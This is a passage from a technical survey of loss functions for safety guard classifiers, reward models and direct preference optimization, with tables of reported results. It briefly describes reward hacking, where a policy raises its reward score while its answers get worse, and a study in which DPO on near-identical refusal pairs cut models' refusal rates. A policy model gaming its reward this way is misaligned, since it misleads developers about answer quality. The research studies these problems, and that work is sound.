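Lek and colleagues also counted the wrong verdicts each guard gave with more than 90% confidence. LLaDA-Guard gave few, while Qwen3Guard gave substantially more, even though Qwen3Guard ranked unsafe examples slightly better on average.

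The comparison does not show that predicting a verdict causes overconfidence. All the other guards in the table predict verdicts, yet their ECE ranges from 0.095 to 0.258, and the lowest is only 0.008 above LLaDA-Guard's. LLaDA-Guard also differs in its underlying model and training data. Its main loss is still logistic loss, applied to the difference in reconstruction scores, with an added term that rewards accurate reconstruction.

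One test compared reconstruction with direct verdicts, using the same LLaDA-Guard parameters for both. Reconstruction improved F1, which combines precision and recall, by about 4 points. The test did not measure calibration or include a model trained only to give verdicts.

Measured calibration also depends on the evaluation procedure. For the smallest Qwen3Guard model on OpenAI's moderation data, Lek and colleagues report an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.288, while *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.045. Lek and colleagues used the guard's strict mode, which may explain part of the gap.

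Another experiment by Lek and colleagues shows that the prompt can affect how a guard classifies the answer. They paired the same 250 safe answers with safe prompts and then with unsafe ones, and had each guard classify only the answer. With unsafe prompts, the share of answers flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and by 6 for LLaDA-Guard. It did not rise for ShieldGemma, which predicts verdicts but uses separate instructions for prompts and answers. So separate instructions can prevent this error without a new training loss.

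Pham and colleagues provide a cleaner test of a loss, because they removed one term and kept the model and data the same. They rewrote 1,000 safety cases in several formats, including conversations and logs of AI agents at work. For each version, their penalty compares the guard's confidence c with r, the average probability it gives the correct label on the other versions:

a × max(0, c − r − d)² + b × max(0, r − c − e)².

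The tolerances are d and e, and a is larger than b, so the penalty is larger for overconfidence than for underconfidence. If c is 0.95, r is 0.60 and d is 0.05, the excess is 0.30 and the penalty is 0.09a. The penalty lowers the guard's confidence even when its verdict on this version is correct, whereas logistic loss would raise that confidence.

The table gives ECE in percentage points, with F1 in parentheses, on three tests in unfamiliar formats.

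| Version of UniGuard | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the penalty | 7.9 (66.4) | 10.0 (64.8) | 5.9 (74.9) |
| Without it | 26.4 (66.0) | 38.1 (66.8) | 25.4 (74.8) |
| Temperature scaling instead | 22.4 (65.9) | 20.7 (64.7) | 12.3 (74.8) |
| Thermometer instead | 9.1 (66.3) | 12.6 (64.8) | 9.0 (74.8) |

Removing the penalty made calibration much worse and hardly changed F1, so in this case the loss clearly affected confidence. But the ablation removed both halves of the penalty together, so it does not show whether the asymmetry matters. The penalty also adds information about how well the guard does on other versions of the same case. Thermometer, which learns a correction to the guard's confidence, achieved about nine tenths of the improvement. On eight ordinary tests with prompts and answers, UniGuard's average ECE was almost the same as that of the guard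 it started from.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard that keeps the standard cross-entropy loss. It checks only prompts, so its label and its decision cover the same text. After training, its developers used held-out data to set a separate threshold for each label, catching more cases in high-risk categories and avoiding false alarms in categories where most requests are legitimate. The smaller of two models flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones, averaged over seven tests.

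The developers credit their results mainly to the data, which pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones on the same topic and in similar words. In an early version, they translated only the harmful prompts into other languages, and the guard flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with almost complete confidence. They corrected this by translating harmless prompts as well.

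## What does a reward model learn from "this answer is better"?

A rater who picks the better of two answers does not say how good either one is, or how much better the winner is. A reward model must still give each answer a numerical score, because developers later train a language model to produce answers that score highly. The loss function determines how far apart training pushes the two scores, and the usual loss function favors ever larger differences.

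### From choices to scores

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each answer has a positive strength s, and that raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability s(A)/(s(A) + s(B)). If the strengths are 3 and 1, they choose A 75% of the time. The score r is the logarithm of the strength, so

P(A preferred) = exp(r(A))/(exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)).

Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Maximizing the product of these probabilities is the same as minimizing the sum of their negative logarithms, so each pair contributes a loss of −log σ(d), where the margin d is the preferred answer's score minus the other's. This logistic loss pushes the preferred answer's score up and the other's down with the same weight, 1 − σ(d).

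Only the differences between scores for the same prompt matter, because adding 10 to every answer's score changes no probability. The model also assumes that preferences are consistent. If raters prefer A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 2 to 1, it implies that they prefer A to C by 6 to 1.

When 70% of raters prefer A, the loss is lowest when A's reward exceeds B's by the log-odds, 0.85. If every rater prefers A, widening the gap always lowers the loss, which is 0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.049 at 3 and 0.000045 at 10, but never reaches zero. In a data set with one label per pair, every comparison counts as unanimous, even those that a second rater would have reversed. The gaps stay finite only because training is short and pairs share parameters.

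An experiment by Liu, Pan and colleagues in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) suggests how large the gaps can become. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 32,768 pairs and compared its predictions with probabilities from a much larger reward model. With no ties in the training data, the small model ranked 94% of held-out pairs correctly, but its cross-entropy was 6.48. Predicting 50% for every pair would have given 0.69, so many of its gaps must have been far too large. When a quarter of the training pairs were ties, for which the best gap is zero, cross-entropy fell to 0.60 and accuracy hardly changed.

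*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a penalty that gives each pair of answers a single, finite optimal score gap. The paper presents this as a guarantee against over-optimization, but a finite gap on the training pairs does not ensure that the model scores new answers correctly.

### Using the strength of a preference

Many developers ask raters how much better the preferred answer is, then discard some of that information. According to Liu and colleagues, the team behind Meta's Llama 3 collected four grades of preference, merged the top two and dropped all pairs with the lower two. Merging grades can hide important differences. Suppose one rejected answer is slightly wordy and another recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine. If both pairs have the same label and the same current gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers, they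 get the same gradient weight.

Several losses use the grades or at least limit the gaps. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes a pair's gap upward at gaps of 0 and 4. In the formulas, k is 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better", and q is 0.75 and 0.95, respectively.

| Loss | Formula | Slightly better, gap 0 | Slightly better, gap 4 | Much better, gap 0 | Much better, gap 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
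| Plain Bradley-Terry | −log σ(d) | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − d) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Required margin | −log σ(d − k) | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| Strength as multiplier | −k log σ(d) | 0.50 | 0.02 | 1.50 | 0.05 |
| Label smoothing | −0.9 log σ(d) − 0.1 log σ(−d) | 0.40 | 0.08, downward | 0.40 | 0.08, downward |
| Graded soft labels | −q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log σ(−d) | 0.25 | 0.23, downward | 0.45 | 0.03, downward |
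| Ordinal, thresholds 0.5, 1.5 and 3 | −log(probability of the grade) | 0.44 | 0.89, downward | 0.95 | 0.27 |

For Llama 2, Meta added a margin to the reward model's loss, ranging from 0 to 3, with larger values for stronger preferences. The margin keeps strong preferences influential for longer, but it is only a soft minimum, because the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' scores grows past it. Multiplying the loss on strong pairs has the same effect as repeating those pairs in the data. This changes how fast their gaps grow, but the loss still falls with every increase in the gap.

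Label smoothing treats every label as 90% certain, so the best gap between the two answers' rewards is the same for every pair, log 9 ≈ 2.2. Graded soft labels set a different target gap for each grade, here 1.1 and 2.9. Liu and colleagues suggest giving the grades a numerical meaning by telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that answer.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) objects that developers choose such margins, multipliers and probabilities by hand. Its ordinal model learns thresholds that divide the possible gaps into grades. The probability that a pair receives a given grade or a lower one is σ(threshold − d), where d is the gap and the threshold is the upper limit of that grade. With the thresholds in the table, "slightly better" covers gaps from 0.5 to 1.5, so at a gap of 1 its probability is σ(0.5) − σ(−0.5) = 0.24.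 When a pair is graded "slightly better", training widens the gap if it is below 1, leaves it alone at 1, and narrows it if it is above 1.

The top grade has no upper limit, so its loss is −log σ(d − 3), which is the required-margin loss with a learned margin. Very strong preferences can therefore still inflate the scores. Afsharrad and colleagues proved that if the model places every training pair in the correct range, multiplying all scores and thresholds by the same factor above 1 always lowers the loss. They add a penalty on large thresholds to stop this inflation.

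Regression trains the reward model without pairs. Raters grade each answer separately, for example from 0 to 4, and training minimizes the squared difference between the model's score and the rating. The model therefore learns to score an answer rated 4 one point higher than an answer rated 3. The ratings set the scale of the scores, but answers with equal ratings get equal scores even when raters prefer one of them.

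### Which loss ranks answers best?

Comparisons between regression and Bradley-Terry training are usually unfair because regression needs ratings and Bradley-Terry needs preferences. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) collected both for the same answers. For each prompt, three to five people rated two answers, then said which they preferred and how strongly, with no option for a tie. The researchers excluded tasks with wide disagreement and those where the average preference was close to zero, which left 7,118 pairs. The preferences added information to the ratings, since raters consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the cases where both had equal helpfulness ratings.

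They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with each loss and tested each model on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks. A model passes a task if it gives the better answer the higher score, and its overall result is its average accuracy over four categories.

| Loss | Trained from scratch | Starting from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
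| Required margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Strength as multiplier | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Regression and the multiplier scored almost the same, and both beat the plain loss, which ignores the strength of preferences. The required margin did no better than the plain loss, even though it uses the same grades as the multiplier. Combining ratings with graded comparisons gave the best result. On a test of this size, differences of half a point could be due to chance.

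*HelpSteer2-Preference* reports that the regression model's scores typically stayed between 0 and 4, while the final Bradley-Terry model's ranged from −33.5 to 2.65 on the RewardBench answers. Developers can use a fixed cutoff to filter answers with the regression model, but not with the Bradley-Terry model.

Afsharrad and colleagues used three smaller models and two data sets to compare the ways of using grades. The table gives RewardBench averages. For the ordinal loss, it uses the symmetric version, which was their best.

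| Data and model | Required margin | Multiplier | Graded soft labels | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | 84.3 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 74.9 | 80.0 | 69.4 | 77.9 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8 | 78.1 | 80.7 | 76.8 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 72.7 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 76.4 |
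| Mean | 75.4 | 76.8 | 73.8 | 78.5 |

The ordinal loss has the best mean but is best in only three of the six rows. On the same data, the required margin does 4.5 points better than the multiplier with Llama but 5.1 points worse with Mistral, so any single row is weak evidence about a loss in general.

The ordinal loss may have a clearer advantage in the size of the model's errors. A Llama reward model trained on HelpSteer2 made 433 ranking errors on RewardBench with the plain loss and 282 with the ordinal loss. In those errors, the average score gap in favor of the worse answer fell from 3.83 to 0.50. Part of that drop may only reflect a smaller scale, because the penalty on thresholds also discourages large scores.

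Liu and colleagues tested finer grades by simulating raters with a large reward model. A 1-billion-parameter Llama reached 76.7% on RewardBench with yes-or-no labels, 80.2% with three levels and 81.0% with five. But the simulation favors fine grades because its labels come from percentages that human raters do not know. If 80% of people would prefer an answer, the five-level label was exactly 0.8, while the yes-or-no label was drawn at random and was wrong one time in five.

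### Why near-identical answers teach so little

The gradient weight measures the push on a pair's score gap, but the effect on the model's parameters also depends on the answers. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, studied this second factor. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, its representation h, and computes the score as w·h + b, where w and b are the parameters of the final layer. The gap is therefore w·(h₁ − h₂), where h₁ belongs to the preferred answer, and the size of the gradient on w is

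(1 − σ(d)) × distance between h₁ and h₂.

The first factor is the prediction error. The formula is exact for the final layer. For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues derived an upper limit that is also proportional to the distance, assuming the network is smooth enough.

Suppose the model misranks two pairs by the same amount, with a gap of −1, so both have a prediction error of 0.73. If the representations are 10 apart in one pair and 0.5 apart in the other, the gradients are 7.3 and 0.37. Even if the model already ranked the distant pair correctly with a gap of 3, that pair's gradient would be 0.47, still larger than the misranked close pair's. Distance also affects how much a given update changes the gap, because the change in a pair's gap is the change in w multiplied by h₁ − h₂. If both pairs were misranked, one step on the distant pair alone would therefore change its gap 400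 times as much as one step on the close pair alone would change the close pair's gap.

Two answers can have similar representations but differ in a detail that decides which is better. In one of the paper's examples, two programs for finding a number's largest prime factor are identical except that one checks whether a candidate factor is prime and the other checks the original number. Across RewardBench, paired answers in the Reasoning category, which covers mathematics and code, were closest in representation and had the smallest gradients. Within groups of pairs that had nearly equal prediction errors, gradients still rose with the distance between the two answers.

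NormBT corrects for this by multiplying each pair's loss by the average distance divided by that pair's distance. If the average is 5, the distant pair, at 10, gets a factor of 0.5 and the close pair, at 0.5, gets a factor of 10, so both gradients become 3.7. But how far a step moves a pair's reward gap depends on the square of the distance, and NormBT cancels only one factor of it. A step of the same size therefore still moves the close pair's gap a twentieth as far.

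They trained gemma-2b-it, a small language model, on 80,000 pairs with each loss and measured accuracy on RewardBench.

| Loss | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 95.25 | 40.35 | 77.97 | 75.41 | 72.25 |
| Required margin | 95.81 | 37.50 | 78.65 | 72.98 | 71.23 |
| Strength as multiplier | 96.09 | 38.38 | 77.57 | 78.09 | 72.53 |
| Label smoothing | 93.85 | 37.72 | 75.95 | 72.28 | 69.95 |
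| NormBT | 95.81 | 39.80 | 77.97 | 80.71 | 73.57 |

Almost all of the gain was in Reasoning. The average rose by 1.2 to 1.7 points with a second model and a second data set. A repeat with five random seeds on 40,000 pairs gave a Reasoning gain of 5.2 points, plus or minus 2.1, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Accuracy on Chat-Hard did not improve, although it also consists of difficult comparisons, such as a good answer against a great one. It changed by at most 0.55 points in all four combinations of model and data. Evidently, pairs can be hard to judge without being close in representation, and a larger gradient on close pairs does not help with those.

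Two further results support the proposed mechanism. On pairs where only one of the two models was right, NormBT's advantage came mostly from close pairs. Adding the correction to label smoothing, which shrinks the prediction error on pairs the model has not yet learned, raised the average score from 69.95 to 73.46. The correction needs a running average of the distance because representations change scale during training. Without the running average, the average score fell to 67.78, well below the score with the plain loss.

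Some close pairs are near-duplicates with arbitrary labels, and NormBT amplifies those too. Xie and colleagues removed pairs with identical ratings and used mostly curated data, so noisier data could give worse results.

### Easy pairs or hard pairs?

Developers can also change the balance by choosing which pairs to train on, but findings on which pairs to choose conflict. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) favor hard pairs. They estimated each pair's gap with a separate model already trained on preferences, then trained a reward model only on the 10% with the smallest gaps.

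| Data set | Hardest 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 |
| Skywork | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 |
| RLHFlow | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 |

On RewardBench, reward models trained on the hardest tenth of the pairs scored higher than those trained on a random tenth for every data set, but they scored higher than models trained on all pairs only for SHP. For Skywork, the loss relative to training on all pairs was concentrated in the Reasoning category, where accuracy fell from 83.5% to 61.4%.

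In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion when they trained language models directly on comparisons, without a reward model. They divided UltraFeedback into three levels of difficulty, trained on 5,000 pairs from each, and found that easier pairs produced better models. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) also found that pairs with only slightly different rewards gave poor results.

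Direct training does not explain the conflict, because Qi and colleagues also tried it on UltraFeedback, and the hardest tenth again beat a random tenth. A more likely explanation is that the papers define difficulty differently. Pang and colleagues used the difference between the two answers' ratings, so their hard pairs are those with similar ratings. Qi and colleagues used the gap that a model estimated between the answers, so their hard pairs include clear-cut cases that the model gets wrong. If the answers are rated 9 and 2 but the model scores them equally, the pair is easy by the first definition and hard by the second. Such pairs have reliable labels and still have a large gradient weight.

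Selecting pairs by the model's gap risks favoring mislabeled ones. Qi and colleagues rank pairs by the signed gap, so those that the model ranks opposite to their labels come first.

Pairs with similar ratings can still be useful. Pang and colleagues got better results when they trained the model to imitate the preferred answer in these pairs than when they left the pairs out.

### Do inflated gaps harm the language model?

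After training the reward model, developers use its scores to train a language model, which in this role they call the policy. The usual objective is the average score of the policy's answers minus λ times a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(score/λ).

If λ is 1 and two answers start equally likely, a score gap of 2 makes the higher-scoring one 7.4 times as likely as the other, and a gap of 10 makes it 22,000 times as likely. Inflating every gap fivefold has the same effect as dividing λ by five, so a developer can undo uniform inflation by raising λ or rescaling the scores.

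Inflation is harder to undo when it affects some scores more than others. Suppose a training program standardizes the scores of four answers by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the last score is 20 instead, they become −0.70, −0.57, −0.45 and 1.72. The third answer is now below average, and the differences among the first three almost disappear. The policy would then learn mainly from the score of 20, even if that score were a mistake.

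Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, added a penalty to the reward model's loss that restrains extreme scores by keeping the sum of the scores in each batch close to zero. A policy trained with the resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model gave answers 40% shorter than one whose reward model was trained with the plain loss, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of helpfulness, was 7% higher. However, the penalty also improved the reward model's ranking of difficult pairs, so the policy may have improved as much because of more accurate rankings as because of smaller scores.

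Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its score while its answers get worse. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) attribute it to overconfident scores on inconsistent or unfamiliar data. Their reward model learns a range of possible scores for each answer. Policies trained with it kept improving for more steps and reached a higher maximum win rate, but this method too changes more than the size of the gaps between scores.

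The gaps between scores can also be too small. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that policy training is slow when the reward model gives similar scores to the answers the policy is likely to produce, however accurately it ranks them. The minimum time to reach a given improvement scales as the variance of these scores to the power −1/3, so if the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is 10 times as long. In the paper's experiments, which rescaled the rewards first, a learned reward model sometimes trained a better policy than the true reward did, because its scores for the likely answers were further apart.

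Neither problem therefore shows up in a reward model's ranking accuracy, or when the model picks the best of several sampled answers, because that choice depends only on which score is highest. Xie and colleagues tested NormBT this way, with up to about 400 answers per prompt, and reward models trained with it picked better answers than those trained with the plain loss. They did not train a policy on the NormBT scores. To isolate the effect of inflated gaps, researchers would have to compress the largest score gaps of a single reward model without changing its rankings, then train one policy on the original scores and another on the compressed ones.

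## What changes when a language model is trained on comparisons directly?

If a reward model's score gaps are too large, a developer can shrink them before using the scores to train a language model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, has no such step because it trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Any increase in the gap between two answers therefore also changes how likely the model is to give them.

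### Probabilities as scores

In the two-stage method, which trains a separate reward model first, the scores determine the best policy's probabilities. Solving the earlier formula for the score, with the strength parameter β in place of λ, gives

score = β × log(new probability / original probability) + constant.

DPO puts this score into the Bradley-Terry loss, where the constant cancels. If Δ is the preferred answer's log-ratio minus the other's, the margin is βΔ and the loss is log(1 + exp(−βΔ)).

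Suppose the original model gives the preferred answer a probability of 2% and the rejected answer 4%, and training changes these to 6% and 1%. The log-ratios are log 3 = 1.10 and log 0.25 = −1.39, so their difference Δ is 2.48. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.25. The odds favoring the preferred answer have risen twelvefold, but the pair's logistic weight has fallen only from 0.50 to 0.44. Every pair starts at a margin of 0, even if the original model already ranks it correctly, because the margin measures change from the original model.

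### Three losses, three target gaps

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) showed that the logistic loss can be replaced with any suitable classification loss that takes βΔ as its margin. Hinge loss gives SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), whose original version also includes an imitation term. Squared loss gives IPO (identity preference optimization), from *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024). The original IPO loss is (Δ − 1/(2β))². Tang and colleagues instead use a target of 1/β for Δ, so their β = 0.2 corresponds to β = 0.1 in the original form.

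Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, 70% of raters prefer the first, and β is 0.1. DPO's logistic loss is lowest when the margin equals the log-odds, 0.85, which is a gap of 0.85/0.1 ≈ 8.5. IPO pulls the gap toward 5 for 70% of the labels and toward −5 for the rest, so its loss is lowest at the average of these targets, 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2. Hinge loss is lowest at a margin of 1, which is a gap of 10.

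If every rater prefers the first answer, DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers grows. IPO's loss is lowest at a gap of 5. Hinge loss is zero for any gap of 10 or more, so training that starts from a gap of zero stops at 10.

| Loss | Raters who prefer the first answer | Best gap | New probability if it started at 50% | New probability if it started at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
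| DPO | 70% | 8.5 | 99.98% | 98% |
| IPO | 70% | 2 | 88% | 7% |
| Hinge | 70% | 10 | 99.995% | 99.6% |
| DPO | 100% | unlimited | 100% | 100% |
| IPO | 100% | 5 | 99.3% | 60% |
| Hinge | 100% | 10 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

DPO turns a 70% preference into near-certainty here because β = 0.1 only weakly penalizes moving away from the starting model. The two-stage method has the same optimum. With β = 1, DPO's optimal gap is 0.85, and an answer that started at 50% ends at exactly 70%.

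### Can DPO override its own restraint?

Raising β does not help when preferences are unanimous, because DPO's best gap is then unlimited for every β. Azar and colleagues concluded that the restraint weakens as preferences become more one-sided, and disappears when they are unanimous. Under IPO, raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers the best gap from 5 to 0.5. An answer that started at 50% probability then rises to 62% instead of 99.3%.

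When each pair has only one label, every preference looks unanimous, and adding raters may not reveal the disagreement. If 80% of people prefer an answer, three randomly chosen raters will all prefer it 51% of the time. Azar and colleagues argue that the two-stage method works better on such data in practice because the reward model never fits it fully, which keeps the differences between its scores finite. DPO loses this accidental protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

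One experiment tested the argument on a problem with three possible answers, each with its own adjustable score, and one comparison per pair. After 18,000 training steps, DPO always chose the answer that had won both its comparisons, whatever the value of β. IPO stayed close to the original probabilities when β was large. These results may not carry over to language models, because their parameters affect many answers at once and developers usually train them with DPO for only a few passes through the data.

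Azar and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping can limit the problem. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, shows how it does so. The slope of DPO's loss with respect to Δ is β × σ(−βΔ) in size. If training effectively stops once this slope falls below a tolerance t, the gap on a unanimous pair ends at

Δ = log(β/t − 1)/β.

With a tolerance of t = 0.0006, close to Kruzhilov's estimate for one set of runs, the final gap is about 51 at β = 0.1 and 275 at β = 0.01, and it peaks at about 460 near β = 0.003. At β = 0.001, the initial slope of 0.0005 is already below the tolerance, so the model barely changes.

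Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with plain gradient descent and measured its drift from the original by KL divergence (the average log-ratio over the model's own outputs). The drift was close to zero at the smallest values of β, 0.83 per token at β = 0.002, and 0.54 at β = 0.01. So β affects the outcome when training is short, partly because it also scales the size of each update. Optimizers that adapt their step sizes hide much of this effect, except when β is very small.

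Label smoothing restores a finite target without early stopping, so the developer can again control the gap through β. With the earlier best margin of 2.2, the best gap is 22 at β = 0.1, which is still very large, but only 2.2 at β = 1.

Another reply is that comparing DPO and IPO at a single β is unfair. Near a gap of zero, DPO's loss has the same shape as a squared loss with a target of 2/β. At β = 0.1 that target is 20, while IPO's is 5, so DPO would need β = 0.4 to match IPO's target early in training. The step sizes also differ, because at the start, with β = 0.1, the slope of IPO's loss, (Δ − 5)², is 10 in magnitude and the slope of DPO's is 0.05.

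### Comparisons between the losses

In 2024, Tang and colleagues tested six losses on a summarization task, varying β for each and judging the summaries with an 11-billion-parameter preference model. For every loss, the summaries improved as the trained model moved away from its starting point, then got worse. The best results were similar across losses and came at similar distances from the starting point, but the best β was about 1 for squared loss and about 10 for most of the others. In a second test with a different judge, the choice of β again seemed to matter more than the choice of loss.

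In other early experiments, IPO had a limited advantage. *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) found it less sensitive to β than DPO on number puzzles. But in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), both methods made a model worse at mathematics and commonsense tests unrelated to its preference data. A likely reason, offered by Tang and colleagues, is that these losses restrain the model only on answers in the training data, whereas KL divergence covers the answers the model itself produces.

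The best recent comparison is *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each of eight methods. On summarization with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, DPO won 91.2% of its comparisons and IPO won 91.4%. With an 8-billion-parameter model on ArenaHard, a test with difficult requests, DPO's win rate was 19.0% and IPO's was 19.1%.

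Whether the loss was pairwise or pointwise mattered more. Pairwise losses, such as DPO and IPO, depend only on the gap between the two answers' scores, while pointwise losses raise the preferred answer's score and lower the other's separately. On ArenaHard, the four pairwise methods had win rates of 19.0% to 21.5%, and the four pointwise methods had win rates of 13.5% to 17.3%. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise training wastes some of the model's capacity on shifting the scores of all answers to a prompt together. On the easier summarization task, the two groups hardly differed.

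In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO and 19 variants, including IPO and hinge loss, using five random seeds each. None of the variants beat DPO's 49.8% on school mathematics problems by a statistically significant amount, and Li estimates that the choice of loss changes the score by about one percentage point. This is only weak evidence that the losses perform equally well, because even a 4.1-point lead failed the strict significance test. Li also kept β at 0.1 throughout, so the losses had different target gaps. In a separate comparison, IPO led DPO 52.2% to 49.1% at 1.5 billion parameters but trailed it 81.4% to 83.9% at 7 billion.

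### Why a preferred answer can become less likely

A pairwise loss can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely, provided the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. Suppose both answers start at 30%, and training lowers the preferred one to 20% and the rejected one to 2%. The gap between their natural log probabilities grows from 0 to 2.3, but the total probability of all remaining answers rises from 40% to 78%.

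In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) traced the effect to similarity between the preferred and rejected answers. A language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, h, and each possible next token as a vector. A token's score is the dot product of h and that token's vector. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves h in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector, and the subtraction removes whatever the two vectors have in common.

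Suppose the first number in each vector stands for disagreement and the second for emphasis, with "No" at (2, 0), "Never" at (3, 1) and "Yes" at (−2, 0). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, −1). One step in that direction changes the score of "No" by −2, "Never" by −4 and "Yes" by +2. "No" gains on "Never" as intended, but only the score of "Yes" rises. Training also changes the token vectors in a way that favors "No", but this does not always make up for the drop in its score.

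In experiments with a single prompt, the probability of "No" in a 1-billion-parameter model fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while the probabilities of variants of "Yes" rose. When the same team trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as "yes".

When DPO lowers the probability of preferred answers, it can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had models answer unsafe prompts twice, then used DPO to train them to prefer refusals. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. The training lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on these prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Razin and colleagues consider the effect often harmless in general instruction following. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that preferred answers also lose probability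 on test data.

Changing the penalty's shape doesn't remove the cause, because for a single pair, every loss that depends only on the gap pushes the parameters along the same line. The shape determines how hard and for how long the loss pushes. Razin and colleagues found similar results with IPO.

Adding an imitation term, −log(probability of the preferred answer), changes the direction of the gradient, and in the refusal experiment it prevented the drop. Some pointwise losses also directly discourage the preferred answer's probability from falling. Cal-DPO, for example, pulls that answer's own log-ratio toward 1/(2β), although it was among the weaker methods on ArenaHard.

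Training on only the 5% of pairs whose answers were least similar raised refusal rates more than the imitation term did. Razin and colleagues measured similarity by adding up the h vectors along each answer, taking the dot product of the two sums, and subtracting the preferred sum's squared length. They adjusted this measure for length when selecting pairs. The more similar the pairs were by the unadjusted measure, the more probability the preferred answers lost. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the loss. Near-identical pairs, which give a reward model too little to learn from, can therefore train a language model toward the wrong behavior.

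### Losses found by automated search

Alfano and colleagues searched for better objectives by representing the loss as a small neural network and repeatedly trying 256 slightly different versions of it. They used each version to train a separate simulated four-legged robot to walk without using one of its legs, then moved the search toward the versions whose robots earned the most true reward. A robot trained directly on that task earned a reward of 3,900.

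| Objective | Clean labels | 10% of labels flipped | 30% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3,528 | 3,082 | 1,519 |
| IPO | 3,618 | 3,162 | 1,133 |
| SLiC | 3,255 | 2,329 | 1,135 |
| Imitation of preferred behavior | 3,287 | 2,733 | 2,049 |
| Loss learned with 30% flipped | 3,931 | 3,834 | 3,417 |

The learned loss reverses DPO's weighting. When the model favors the rejected behavior, the comparison has almost no effect, and the model learns almost entirely from an imitation term. The comparison's effect grows as the model favors the preferred behavior more strongly. This suits noisy data, because a pair that the model ranks opposite to its label is more likely to be mislabeled.

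The learned loss shapes did not transfer to language models. Those that put more weight on pairs the model already ranked correctly performed poorly, which Alfano and colleagues attribute to over-optimization on sparse data. They then designed a loss by hand that starts with imitation and gradually switches to comparisons. Its best version had a higher AlpacaEval win rate than DPO in all three tests, by 1.5 to 8.8 points. After an adjustment for answer length, it led by about one point in two tests and trailed by 1.9 in the third.

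*Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) searched on language models from the start. GPT-4 wrote about 100 candidate losses as code, and the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each valid one. Their chosen loss, DiscoPOP, blends two familiar penalties. With x = βΔ,

loss = (1 − s) × log(1 + exp(−x)) + s × exp(−x), where s = σ(x/0.05).

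This loss is close to logistic loss at negative margins and to exponential loss at positive ones. Exponential loss is higher near zero, so switching from one to the other creates a hump, and the loss rises between margins of about −0.12 and 0.07. Every pair starts at a margin of 0, where the upward slope initially pushes the model toward the rejected answer. Tang and colleagues require any valid preference loss to slope downward at 0.

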